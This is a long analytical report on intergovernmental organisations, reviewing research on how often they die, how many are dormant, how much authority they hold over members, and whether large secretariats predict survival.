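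Governments dissolved the League of Nations instead of reforming it partly because it had failed at its central task of preventing war, and partly because two of the powers that won the Second World War had reasons to avoid it. The United States had never joined, and the League had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for invading Finland. Its staff were in no position to resist. The League had cut their numbers when the war isolated Geneva in 1940, and many of those who remained had scattered to other cities. League officials at the 1945 conference that founded the UN at first had no assigned seats. About 200 of the League's staff later worked for the UN.

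The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which promoted computing, lasted from 1974 to 1988 and had 40 member states and 82 staff. Debre and Dijkstra attribute its end to a fast-changing field and competition from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. In their sample, it was one of only four bodies with large secretariats that died. The other three had all gone through a shock on the scale of a world war or the collapse of the Soviet bloc.

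### The view that these bodies never die

For decades most scholars assumed that international organisations rarely end. In 1998 the political economist Susan Strange asked why they never die, and in 2009 the economist Peter Bernholz wrote that they seem "immortal or at least long-lived".

In 1984 the political scientist Robert Keohane made the most influential argument for why international institutions "tend to evolve rather than to die". Creating an organisation is hard, because governments must negotiate its rules without knowing how they will work out. Running it is much easier, and it becomes more useful as officials gain experience and more states adapt to its rules. Adding a new task to an old body is also easier than founding another. Governments therefore have reason to keep even a mediocre organisation, and to reform it when their needs change.

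Other scholars stressed habit or self-interest. Governments may come to take an organisation's practices for granted and stop considering alternatives. Its staff have jobs to protect, so when one task is finished they look for another. Realists, who see international bodies as tools of powerful states, were the main dissenters. They expected organisations to fall when power shifted, though perhaps with a delay.

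The Bank for International Settlements is one of the best examples in support of the traditional view. Governments founded it in 1930, mainly to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War, which ended two years later. In 1944 the conference that created the International Monetary Fund called for the bank's liquidation "at the earliest possible moment", partly because it had helped Germany during the war. The bank still operates. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni credits its survival to a second task in its statute, cooperation between central banks, and to an income that did not depend on governments. European central bankers also lobbied to keep it.

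But generalising from survivors is a mistake. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni points out that scholars wrote at length about why NATO outlived the Cold War but seldom compared it with alliances that had dissolved. Her count of 218 deaths disproves the claim that intergovernmental organisations never die. The 61 successions are a particular problem for Keohane's argument, because in each of them governments went to the effort of building a new organisation when they could in principle have reformed the old one.

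Still, a weaker version of the traditional view holds up fairly well. In their first twenty years, bodies have had roughly a 1% chance of dying each year, so few die in any given year even though many eventually do. Of the 47 IGOs that existed just before the First World War, 31 were still working after 1929. Eleven of the 24 IGOs that governments founded before 1900 were operating in 2015.

These bodies also usually survive losing members. States have announced their withdrawal from an IGO more than 400 times since 1913. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) examined withdrawals across 532 bodies and found that they did not, on average, raise the risk of death. The risk did rise when a founding member left. Bodies were more likely to survive when an economically powerful state left, possibly because the departure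 pushed the remaining members to reform or because the state later came back.

The arguments about cost and habit may also explain more than the death counts suggest. If they are right, governments will tolerate an organisation that achieves little, and these datasets count such an organisation as alive.

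## How many surviving bodies are dormant?

The economic organisations in Gray's 2018 study were dormant in about 42% of the years in which they still existed. This figure pools the years of young and old bodies, so it is not the chance that a new body will go dormant. Gray also judged output by how much the members traded with each other, which depends on many things besides the organisation. There seems to be no comparable figure for bodies that deal with other subjects.

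### Meetings and trade

Gray chose economic organisations because most of them share an observable goal, increasing trade among their members. She started from the Correlates of War list and kept only the bodies that try to create at least a free-trade area. She followed the remaining 70 from 1948 to 2013, and they lasted 19 years on average. They range from the European Union to the Mano River Union, which links Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea.

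For each year, Gray first checked whether the organisation was active at all. She used the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a directory that records meetings, and added reports of meetings from the news digest Keesing's. She counted a body as dead for any year in which the Yearbook left it out or marked it as inactive.

She then compared trade among the members with the predictions of a gravity model, which economists use to estimate how much two countries would normally trade, given the size of their economies and the distance between them. The model here also adjusts for a shared border, language or colonial past. Trade below that estimate suggests that something, possibly politics, is holding it back.

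Gray combined the results for all pairs of members into one figure per organisation per year. Suppose a body met in a given year and the model predicted $10 billion of trade among its members. Gray would classify the body as a "zombie", meaning dormant, if they traded $8 billion, and as alive if they traded $11 billion.

| | Members trade less than predicted | Members trade as much as predicted or more |
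|---|---|---|
| Body active that year | Zombie | Alive |
| Body missing from the Yearbook or marked inactive | Dead | Dead |

These are the rules in the article's text. A summary table in the same article instead classifies inactive bodies with high trade as living. If Gray used the table's version for her count, the living share would be too high.

By this measure, about 52% were alive, nearly 38% were zombies and about 10% were dead. The zombies included the Black Sea Economic Cooperation, the Community of Sahel-Saharan States, and GUAM (Georgia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Moldova).

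Gray checked her scores against a survey of experts, an index of economic integration, and a record of how far members had carried out their agreements. The scores agreed closely, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83 (a measure of how well different scores move together, where 1 is the maximum). This agreement is some reassurance that she identified the right organisations, but weaker evidence that she got the timing right, because the survey did not track organisations over time and the index covered only 19 agreements.

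### What the 38% counts

These percentages appear to be shares of organisation-years, because Gray coded each organisation separately for each year and a body could move between categories and back. Her summary describes them as shares of the organisations in her sample, which would mean that about 27 of the 70 were zombies. Seventy bodies with an average life of 19 years would give about 1,330 organisation-years, of which about 500 would be zombie years.

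Among surviving bodies, 42% of organisation-years are dormant (38 out of every 90). The true share could be somewhat higher, because Gray's dead category includes organisations that exist in name and may have a formal secretariat but never meet. If every body in that category still existed on paper, 48% of organisation-years would be dormant. Her unusual definition of dead also helps explain why only 10% of her observations are dead, while 39% of the IGOs founded between 1815 and 2005 had ended by 2015.

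Another of Gray's rules lowers the dormant share. She coded every organisation as alive in its founding year, whatever it did. Those 70 founding years are about 5% of the total, and excluding them raises the dormant share among surviving bodies from 42% to about 45%. The rule applied to some projects more than once, because Gray's 70 bodies include successive versions of the same project. Governments in Central America relaunched their integration scheme under three names, and those in Central Asia went through five versions in about twenty years.

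A count of organisation-years also gives more weight to long-lived bodies, but a forecaster asking about a new body would want to count each founding once.

The forecaster would also want to know when dormancy sets in. Suppose 100 bodies each last twenty years. If all of them work well for twelve years and then go dormant for eight, none is dormant at age ten. If 40 go dormant almost at once and the other 60 never do, 40 are dormant at age ten. Dormant years make up about 40% of the total in both cases.

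Gray's results are weak evidence against the idea that most bodies start well and run down steadily. She mainly studied why bodies go dormant, which she linked to the autonomy and location of their secretariats, but her statistical models also included each organisation's age. Age made no clear difference. In the model with the most data (949 organisation-years), each extra year changed the odds of being a zombie instead of alive by about 0.2%, with a margin of error of roughly 4% either way. The evidence is weak because, over ten years, that margin allows for anything from a 30% fall in the odds to a 50% rise. The model also held constant other things that change as a body ages, such as the wealth of its members.

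The article does not report how many of the 70 bodies were zombies five, ten and twenty years after they were founded, or how often zombies recover, which matters just as much for a forecast. PoliSciData, a directory of research data, lists a replication dataset for the study. If the files contain the coding for each organisation and year, a researcher could calculate both figures.

Even then the sample would be small. The 1,330 organisation-years are far from independent, since a body that is dormant one year is likely to be dormant the next. If no body ever changed category, the data would amount to only 70 observations, and the margin of error around 42% would be about 12 percentage points either way.

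### Does low trade mean that a body is dormant?

Gray defends her trade test as a minimal one. An organisation can't force companies to export, but it can help remove the political obstacles that keep trade below its normal level. If members of a free-trade body still trade less than their size and location would predict, the body has probably done little of what its founders intended.

It is less safe to infer that a body is alive because its members trade heavily with one another. They may do so because of some other agreement, and Gray acknowledges that overlapping memberships make it hard to know which organisation is responsible. A body that met once a year and did nothing else would count as alive if its members traded enough. Gray also compares trade with a predicted level, not with trade before the founding, so a body can score well because its members already traded heavily before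 it existed.

The position of the dividing line is also somewhat arbitrary. Economists fit a gravity model to actual trade, so the pairs of countries that trade more than predicted roughly balance those that trade less. A group of countries chosen at random, with no shared organisation, might fall below the line about half the time. If Gray had drawn the line at 20% below the prediction, she would have classified fewer organisations as zombies without any change in what they did.

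These problems could make the 42% either too high or too low. The same test also seems hard to apply outside economics, because there is no formula for how many safety standards or scientific assessments a group of governments would normally produce without an organisation.

### Bodies that are hard to classify

A single meeting can change how a body is classified. Gray moved the Arab Maghreb Union from zombie to alive in 2013, after its full meeting the year before. She mentions the meeting and the union's new plans for integration, but not any rise in trade, although her rule for living bodies requires both. She was stricter with the Mano River Union, moving it only from dead to zombie when it began to meet more often in 1992 while its members still traded little.

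Her data end in 2013, so they could not show whether the Arab Maghreb Union's revival lasted. It doesn't seem to have, and Dijkstra and Debre, who counted the union as dead in 2022, did not recognise the revival. The union had a functioning office but held very few meetings, which led to little trade, so it is best described as dormant both before and after 2013.

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) is hard to classify for a different reason. The trade test does not count its later work in peacekeeping. Gray accepts that her measure misses bodies that do well in a new role, and thinks a few in her sample may have done so. She tried to allow for this by adding a measure of how transparent each organisation's bureaucracy was, and her conclusions about the causes of dormancy barely changed. But transparency is a very indirect sign of a new role, and the check did not alter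 the 38% figure.

A 1975 prediction that ECOWAS would fail to free up trade would have been largely right, even though ECOWAS later took on peacekeeping. A forecast about a new body therefore needs to specify whether work outside the founding purpose counts. It also needs a date, because a new role can fade too. One of the assessments Gray cites for the strength of ECOWAS's peacekeeping dates from 1995, so it can't show how the organisation performs today.

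Nolte (2022), in *A new Unasur*, reports that opinion was divided on whether the Union of South American Nations (UNASUR) was dead or a zombie. A study by Nolte and Guillaume Long, a former foreign minister of Ecuador, concluded that it still existed, and a growing number of people were calling for its revival. Under Gray's rules, its status would depend first on whether the Yearbook's editors still listed it as active. Under the Correlates of War rule on disuse, it might take ten years to determine. Neither rule is much help to a government that must decide now whether to revive UNASUR or start another organisation.

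### Comparing a body with its own past

Gray has since moved away from a single test of output. *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) proposed a broader range of conditions than existence or death. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, which the United Nations University published in August 2026, turned this into a method that policymakers could use.

The method starts with two questions: whether an organisation is holding more or fewer meetings than it recently did, and whether it is producing more or less of what its mandate requires. The relevant output depends on the body. It might be loans for a bank, resolved cases for a court, or reporting rules for a climate agreement. Each combination of answers points to a likely condition:

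| | Fewer meetings | Same number of meetings | More meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less output | Decline | Stagnation | Stagnation or transition |
| Same output | Stagnation | Life | Stagnation or transition |
| More output | Change | Change | Life (growth) |

Gray warns that some combinations are ambiguous. A body that meets more often without producing more may be meeting out of routine, or its members may be negotiating a reform. Researchers can tell which only by observing the body over several periods. She also stresses that the labels do not measure effectiveness, since a busy organisation may achieve little and a declining one may have finished its job.

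Comparing a body with its own past is a fairer test than trade when the body's work has changed, and it can apply to any subject. But it has a serious limitation for new organisations, which have no past to use as a baseline. It can also rate a body too favourably if it has been stuck for a long time. The Conference on Disarmament has been deadlocked for so many years that deadlock is its baseline, so the table would place it under "Life". Gray's text avoids this by also counting meetings and output that stay flat at a low level as stagnation. Someone then has to decide what counts as low, which the comparison with the body's own past was supposed to make unnecessary.

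Stagnation is also a wider category than dormancy. Gray calls the World Bank of the 1950s stagnant, after the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, had largely taken over post-war reconstruction. The bank was still approving loans, mainly for infrastructure and energy, but it did little economic research and its activities were narrow. In the 1960s its president, George Woods, made research central to its lending and turned the bank towards development. Few people would call an active lender dormant, so a future count of stagnant bodies could not be compared directly with the 38% from 2018.

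#### Can dormancy be useful?

A dormant organisation can keep its legal powers, records and contacts between governments at low cost, and its members can revive it when politics changes. Gray's main example is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States set up in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. The organisation lost its central purpose as the aid ran down in the 1950s, and talks on a European free-trade area failed. Its members kept meeting, which gave them a place to negotiate a new role, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which worked on economic data, country reviews and development aid.

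Governments may even want a body to be idle most of the time. In her earlier study, Gray mentions the Regional Security System in the Caribbean, founded in 1982, which has done little since the invasion of Grenada in 1983 apart from occasional military exercises. She thinks standby arrangements are more common in security than in economics. Inactivity is probably a sign of failure in a trade body, but not in a security body meant for emergencies.

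These examples show that dormant bodies can revive, but not how likely that is. Gray picked the European organisation because it recovered. The Arab Maghreb Union also kept its office, but attempts to restart it achieved very little. The possibility of revival is a reason to be careful about closing a dormant body, but without a count of how many recover, it is a poor reason to expect that one will become active again.

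The cause of the inactivity may be a better guide. Gray distinguishes between bodies whose members will not authorise action and bodies whose secretariat lacks the staff or skills to carry it out. More money can help the second kind, but it can't settle a quarrel between members. For example, a larger secretariat would not have persuaded Libya to take over the Maghreb union's presidency.

#### Four Caribbean organisations

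Gray also compares four organisations in the Caribbean, where the members have small economies and trade little with one another:

- The West Indian Federation, which joined ten territories in 1958, collapsed by 1962 after Jamaica and then Trinidad and Tobago left. It was a political union and not an IGO in the usual sense.
- The Association of Caribbean States, founded in 1994, gave up on economic integration and now works on matters such as tourism, transport and disaster management. Gray places it under change.
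- The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), founded in 1973, moves between life, change and stagnation.
- The Organization of Eastern Caribbean States, founded in 1981 by a smaller and more similar group, built a monetary union and has remained active throughout.

Of these, CARICOM best shows why dormancy is hard to measure. It regularly holds meetings and issues plans and communiqués, but its leaders have complained for years that governments do not carry out what they agree. A researcher would call it active based on its documents but might call it dormant based on its completed policies. Some of its specialised agencies also have clearer mandates and work better than the community itself, so a study of only the parent body can miss much of an organisation's real work.

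### Counts that go beyond economic bodies

The broadest list of inactive organisations comes from the same Yearbook that Gray used for meetings. The Union of International Associations' *Number of international organizations by type* (2024) lists 296 conventional intergovernmental bodies and another 925 that are "dissolved or apparently inactive". The 925 include organisations that governments formally closed, perhaps many decades ago, so it would be a mistake to conclude that three quarters of all such bodies (925 of 1,221) are dormant. The total also grows as more bodies end, and falls only if some revive.

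The Yearbook also covers far more than the organisations in academic datasets. It lists 925 inactive bodies, more than four times the 200 that have ended in the Correlates of War data. For less conventional bodies, such as those that another organisation created, it lists 1,919 intergovernmental entries as current and 1,949 as inactive. That inactive category also combines dissolved and dormant bodies, and the Yearbook includes many entries that some readers may not regard as organisations, according to the Union of International Associations' *Yearbook of International Organizations Online User Guide*.

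*Inertia and change in the constellation of international governmental organizations, 1981–1992* (Shanks, Jacobson and Kaplan, 1996) improved on this by starting with all the bodies that existed in 1981. It found that a third of them were defunct by 1992. Most Soviet-bloc organisations and many regional bodies in developing countries had vanished or become inactive.

That is a much higher rate than in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, where 5% of bodies died in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s. Dormancy may explain some of the difference, since Shanks and her colleagues counted inactive bodies as defunct even if they had not formally ended. But they also appear to have included emanations, which die more often, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give a dormancy rate. The period also included the collapse of the Soviet Union, which makes it a poor guide to calmer decades.

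Better data may come from a project that Gray began in 2016. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, her students search news articles, press releases and meeting notes and record on a timeline what each organisation did, such as signing agreements or holding workshops. This would measure output directly instead of inferring it from trade. But the project started with 75 economic organisations, so it will not by itself show how common dormancy is in other fields.

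For now, a forecaster who needs a figure for a surviving body in another field has to start from the economic one and widen it. A reasonable range for the chance that such a body is dormant in a given year is 30% to 55%. This covers the sampling error around 42% and the higher shares that result from leaving out founding years or including bodies that exist only in name. The range is a judgement, and it could be wrong if economic bodies are unusually prone to dormancy. They may well be, because many promise more integration than their members ever came close to achieving.

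## How many bodies gain authority over their members?

Perhaps 4% of all the intergovernmental organisations that governments have founded have substantial formal authority, or 12% of those still active. Both figures are rough, because researchers have scored only a few dozen organisations in detail. The strongest voting rules mostly date from an organisation's founding, and later gains in power have often taken decades. A published figure of 6.4% falls between these two estimates only by coincidence, since it comes from the size of a research sample.

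### Delegation and pooling

The larger of the two main scoring projects divides authority into two parts. Governments delegate when they give powers to organs they do not control, such as a secretariat or a court. They pool when they give up national vetoes and accept votes they might lose. *From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) scores 76 organisations on both, from 0 to 1, for each year between 1950 and 2010.

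They look at six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, amending the treaty, setting the budget, dealing with members that don't pay, and making policy. For delegation, they ask whether an independent organ helps set the agenda, whether the final decision has to pass through such an organ, and how strong any court or tribunal is. They then average the answers.

The pooling score starts with the voting rule. A simple majority earns 1, a larger majority 0.66 and unanimity 0.33. The score is lower if decisions do not fully bind members or if governments must ratify them. Suppose an organisation adopts conventions by simple majority, but the conventions are only conditionally binding (a weight of 0.75) and apply only to states that ratify them (0.5). Multiplying by these weights reduces the score from 1 to 0.375, because each government can still stay out.

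The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) ranks in the top tenth of the 76 bodies on delegation. Its secretariat drafts the budget and has the sole right to propose policy in every area except peacekeeping. Private individuals can bring cases to its court, whose rulings take direct effect in member states. But governments have kept their vetoes on almost everything, so ECOWAS ranks in the bottom third on pooling.

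The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation scores zero on delegation and close to zero on pooling. Its secretariat has no formal part in setting the agenda, and its members decide everything by consensus. Its common projects aren't binding on members, so a decision on one would score about 0.08 (0.33 × 0.25).

Most of the 76 organisations score closer to the South Asian association than to the top of the scale. Three quarters of the delegation scores, with each organisation counted once per year, are 0.26 or lower. Independent organs often help prepare decisions, but their median score for final decisions is zero.

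### The International Authority Database

Zürn and colleagues focus more on what an organisation can do to its members than on how it runs itself. They score seven functions, from setting the agenda to punishing members that break the rules. For each function, they rate the organisation's autonomy and how far its decisions bind members, then take the square root of the product. Two ratings of 0.5 give a score of 0.5, while ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, even though both pairs have the same average.

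These are the average scores for 34 organisations over all the years studied:

| Function | What it covers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Deciding which policies members consider | 0.45 |
| Norm interpretation | Settling disputes about what the rules mean | 0.37 |
| Rule making | Adopting rules and policies | 0.32 |
| Knowledge generation | Collecting and analysing information | 0.27 |
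| Enforcement | Imposing costs on members that break the rules | 0.17 |
| Monitoring | Checking whether members comply | 0.14 |
| Evaluation | Reviewing the organisation's own work | 0.02 |

Governments have been much more willing to let an organisation propose rules than to let it check their compliance. This matters for any new body whose founders hope it will carry out inspections.

Across all seven functions, the average score in 2010 was 0.27. The European Union had the highest score, at 0.70, and the Arab Maghreb Union scored zero.

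The two projects often disagree about which organisations are strong. Zürn and colleagues rank the 33 organisations that appear in both:

| Organisation | Rank in the International Authority Database | Rank on delegation | Rank on pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 2 | 19 | 7 |
| International Monetary Fund | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| Food and Agriculture Organization | 7 | 21 | 4 |
| UNESCO | 16 | 26 | 1 |
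| Bank for International Settlements | 26 | 9 | 3 |

No organisation is in the top ten in all three rankings. UNESCO ranks first on pooling because its members have given up the national veto in all six kinds of decision, but few of those decisions require governments to do much at home. The United Nations does better in the database because the Security Council can impose sanctions.

Rankings can also change when researchers revise their method. Hooghe and Marks (2014) found in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank pooled more authority than any other organisation they studied. In the later version of the scores for the same year, the fund ranks 18th of 33 and the bank 11th. One likely reason is that the earlier version considered only final decisions, while the later one also counts how members set the agenda.

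### Where the 6.4% comes from

Debre and Dijkstra write that 34 organisations have considerable authority, which is 6.4% of the 534 in the Correlates of War data. They credit the number to a 2018 book by Zürn. These organisations are almost certainly the sample used for the International Authority Database, which also has 34 organisations.

Zürn and colleagues listed 174 organisations that were active in 2012, sorted them by region and subject, and selected about 20%. The resulting sample of 34 is not a count of strong organisations, since it includes the Arab Maghreb Union and the Commonwealth Secretariat, which both scored zero in 2010. The 6.4% is only the size of the sample relative to a different list.

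As a rough base rate, at least four of the 34 organisations (12%) scored above 0.5 in 2010: the European Union, the United Nations, the Andean Community and the IMF. The 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary, and with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. If 12% is right for all 174 active organisations, about 20 of them had this much authority, or about 4% of the 534 organisations in Correlates of War, which include those that have ended.

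Even the 12% may be too high, because the researchers deliberately chose well-known organisations in some categories. They checked for bias in the features that usually predict an organisation's design and report finding none. But the sample includes the UN, the World Bank, the World Trade Organization, the World Health Organization and NATO, and a purely random draw would have had only about a one in five chance of picking each of them.

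### How authority changes with age

Many organisations gain some power after their founding. Hooghe and colleagues found that delegation rose in 44 of their 76 organisations (58%) and fell in only five. Pooling rose in 37 (49%), fell in 12 and stayed the same in 27. Most changes were modest. Only 25 organisations' delegation scores ever moved by as much as a tenth of the scale.

These shares would be too optimistic for a newly founded body, which would have to survive and grow before it resembled the organisations in the sample. In *International Authority*, Hooghe et al. (2017) looked for organisations with at least 30 permanent staff, annual meetings and a formal structure, and allowed each to miss one of their criteria. They found that only two of the 76 had been formally dissolved, whereas more than a third of all IGOs have ended.

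Neither project reports how long organisations typically wait for their first increase in authority, but the averages suggest that authority grows slowly. Among the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975 to 2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24. Three quarters of the increase came after 1992, when some of these organisations were already more than forty years old. The political climate of those years probably mattered more than age. Hooghe and colleagues suggest that democracies were then willing to impose international rules on reluctant states, which may not be true in the coming decades. *International authority* (Lenz, Haftel and colleagues, 2023) extends the scores to 2019, so researchers can check whether the rise continued.

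Individual cases also point to long waits:

- The International Maritime Organization first met in 1959. In 1972 it began to use tacit consent, under which a government is bound by a new rule unless it objects in time.
- The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe began in 1975 as an occasional conference and acquired a secretariat and a ministerial council in 1990.
- The Commonwealth, whose secretariat dates from 1965, created a procedure in 1995 for suspending members that violate constitutional rule.

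A few organisations that start weak become strong. OTIF, which oversees international rail transport, rose from 0.04 on pooling in 1950 to 0.54 in 2010. Hooghe and colleagues call it "uniquely dynamic", and most organisations with high pooling had it from the start. By contrast, the Rhine commission, founded in 1815, still scored zero on delegation in 2010.

The International Authority Database shows the same persistence. Formal authority typically differs by 0.17 between organisations but varies by only 0.057 within one organisation over time, even though the researchers followed each for an average of 49 years. An organisation's founding rules are therefore a fairly good guide to its formal authority decades later.

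The wording of the founding treaty may affect how an organisation develops. The *Online appendix for “A Theory of International Organization”* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) found that organisations with open-ended treaties took on more policy areas over time, as did those whose members had more in common culturally and politically. However, an organisation that covers more policy areas does not necessarily have more power over its members.

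### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, shows how an organisation can gain powers without rewriting its treaty. The agency began work in 1957 under a statute that let it inspect only projects it assisted or activities that governments agreed to place under its supervision.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In practice, inspectors concentrated on material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had been under safeguards for years. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.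 Each government decides whether to accept it.

The two main expansions came 13 and 40 years after the agency began work. Both depended on governments signing further agreements, so a forecaster who read only the statute would have missed both expansions. The second also followed a serious failure.

The scoring projects also miss much of this history. Hooghe and colleagues rank the IAEA among the organisations that pool the most authority, and note that it can suspend a member by a two-thirds vote of its board and its general conference. But inspection is not one of the six kinds of decision they score. Zürn and colleagues score monitoring, but their sample did not include the IAEA.

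### Does authority change what governments do?

Hooghe et al. distinguish formal authority from effect so that researchers can test whether one leads to the other. The African Union, for example, ranks sixth of 33 in the International Authority Database, partly because of its enforcement powers, but as of 2022 it had never used its right to intervene in a member state. Authority does seem to help an organisation reach decisions, though whether governments then change their behaviour is a separate question. Sommerer et al. found that pooling improved decision-making performance.

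The broadest evidence on that question concerns treaties, including many that created no organisation. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), reviewed the research on treaties' effects. According to Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies. The team then combined the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

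In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman concluded that most treaties had not achieved their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance were the exception, with consistently positive results. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms also did better, and Poirier and Hoffman recommend such mechanisms to make treaties in other fields more effective.

The comparisons by subject and enforcement were probably planned, since *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a protocol for a review of this kind, had listed both in advance. But it also listed several others, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance.

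The case for enforcement is also weaker than it looks. Governments are more likely to accept penalties for breaking rules they already intend to keep, so treaties with penalties might do better even if nobody used the penalties. Similarly, countries that expect to trade more have a reason to sign trade treaties, so their trade might grow even if the treaties had no effect.

Other biases could make treaties look less effective than they are. If a treaty changes what everyone considers acceptable, governments that never joined may change their behaviour too, and a comparison of members with non-members would show little effect. The 224 studies also cover only a small part of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, and researchers may have concentrated on ambitious treaties, such as those on human rights, and neglected routine ones that work without attracting much attention.

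The review is therefore good evidence that a binding promise often changes little, but it does not give the share of international organisations that are ineffective. An organisation can also do things that a written promise cannot, such as lend money or send inspectors. If enforcement does help, it is a bad sign that most organisations score low on monitoring and enforcement in the International Authority Database.

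### Influence without formal authority

Some organisations change what governments do with little power to give orders. Hooghe and colleagues found that many global standard-setting organisations score zero on dispute settlement, because they have no court or tribunal that can rule against a member. Governments and companies often follow their standards anyway, since incompatible equipment is of little use.

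A standard can also gain legal force from another organisation. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, writes voluntary food standards. Under World Trade Organization rules in force since 1995, a food-safety measure that conforms to these standards is presumed lawful. A government that sets stricter limits may have to justify them scientifically in a trade dispute. The commission gained influence over national law without any new power, much as the IAEA gained inspection rights through the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

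Information can have a similar effect, as with the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The FAO does better in the International Authority Database than on delegation partly because Zürn and colleagues give credit for expert knowledge. Rankings can also put pressure on governments. Many changed their business regulations to improve their position in the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, although no treaty required them to. But such influence depends on trust, and the bank ended the report in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data.

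Lending can give an organisation a great deal of power over members that need the money. The World Bank and the IMF attach conditions to their loans and check whether borrowers meet them. Hooghe and Marks point out that this mainly affects the borrowers, not the countries whose votes approve the loans, so the IMF can have great power over an indebted government but little over its largest shareholders.

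Money can also make an organisation consequential much faster than a gradual increase in legal powers can. The World Bank opened in June 1946 and approved its first loan, to France, in May 1947.

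## Does a large and independent secretariat predict survival?

A large secretariat predicts survival. In the main study, bodies with more than 50 permanent staff died at roughly a tenth to a quarter of the rate of smaller ones, although only four large bodies in the sample had died. Secretariats that act independently of governments also tend to belong to bodies that stay active and perform well, but the evidence covers narrower groups of organisations. None of this research shows that hiring more staff would help a body survive.

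### Staff size and the risk of death

Debre and Dijkstra asked why some organisations survive pressures that end others. They expected flexible treaties to help a body adapt, strong institutions to make it costly to replace, and a large secretariat to supply officials who would work to save it. They tested these ideas on their sample of 150 bodies, alongside explanations that have nothing to do with design:

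| Factor | How they measured it | Link with the risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty flexibility | Withdrawal and amendment clauses, a loosely worded mandate, majority voting | None overall |
| Institutionalisation | Strong powers, such as a court or means of enforcement | None clear |
| Staff size | More than 50 permanent staff | Much lower risk |
| War | Use of force between members | None clear |
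| Power shifts | How military and economic power is spread among members | None clear |
| Austerity | Changes in members' GDP | None clear |
| Competition | Number of bodies in the same field and region | None clear |

The threshold was 50 staff because smaller secretariats mostly organise meetings, translate and give legal advice, while larger ones usually have divisions that work on policy. Fifty was also about the median in the sample. Bodies with more members do not always have more staff. A Latin American body for plant and animal health had eight founding states and 300 staff, while the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms exports, had 42 members and 13 staff.

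Their statistical model compares each body that died with others that had reached the same age. The published coefficients convert into these hazard ratios:

| Model | Hazard ratio for a large staff | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and outside pressures, since 1945 | 0.10 | 0.02–0.46 |
| All factors, 1815–2014 | 0.23 | 0.07–0.80 |
| All factors, since 1945 | 0.11 | 0.02–0.59 |
| All factors, with each kind of flexibility separate, since 1945 | 0.10 | 0.02–0.61 |

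The ranges are wide because only four large bodies died. One of them, the Rhineland Commission, closed in 1934, so the estimates for the period since 1945 depend on at most three deaths.

These ratios give rough forecasts. About 10% of all bodies end without a formal successor within twenty years, and about a quarter of bodies have at least 50 staff. With a hazard ratio of 0.23, about 12% of small bodies and 3% of large ones would end this way. With a ratio of 0.80, at the weak end of the range, the figures would be 10.5% and 8.5%.

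A large staff did not protect a body from replacement by a new organisation. The hazard ratios for replacement, between 1.7 and 2.7, would mean a higher risk, but the margins of error were too wide to tell. Debre and Dijkstra had not expected staff to resist replacement, since officials often help to set up the successor and may find jobs there. Institutionalisation mattered more, as bodies with medium or strong institutions had about a fifth of the replacement risk of those with weak ones.

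Majority voting was a partial exception to the finding that flexibility doesn't matter. Bodies that used it were more likely than others to die when young and less likely to die later. Of the 60 such bodies in the sample, 12 died, at an average age of 15. The authors say the effect reverses at roughly ten years, though their coefficients imply 12 or 13. They suggest that coalitions of voters may take time to settle, but they did not test this. Because the study included so many factors, this result alone is not enough reason to lower a new body's estimated chance of survival for using majority voting.

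### Gaps in the staff records

Debre and Dijkstra found exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 bodies, and most of the gaps were for bodies that had failed. They filled the gaps from written descriptions where they could. If nothing in the literature suggested a sizeable bureaucracy, they classified the body as small. This is a reasonable guess, but it could create part of the link between size and survival, because a body that closes early leaves few records and researchers may class it as small for that reason.

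Missing staff figures can greatly affect this comparison. The International Refugee Organization was large, but the *Yearbook of International Organizations* has no staff figure for it, so Dijkstra and Debre did not count it among the large bodies when they tallied deaths across the whole Correlates of War list. They reported that 6 of the 126 bodies with at least 50 staff had died (5%). By subtraction, 134 of the other 408 had died (33%).

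The five major bodies whose deaths were later added by hand all seem to have had at least 50 staff. Including them raises the share of large bodies that died to about 9% (11 of 128). That is still far below the share for the other bodies, but the gap is narrower than in the published count.

Another problem is that the researchers used staff figures from the last year for which the Yearbook had a number. Organisations often shrink before they close, so a small staff can be a result of decline rather than a cause of it. The refugee organisation went from nearly 2,900 staff in 1949 to 677 by the end of 1951. The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which had 137 member states, appears in the data with five staff, probably because the figure describes the small oversight body that remained after members privatised the satellite business.

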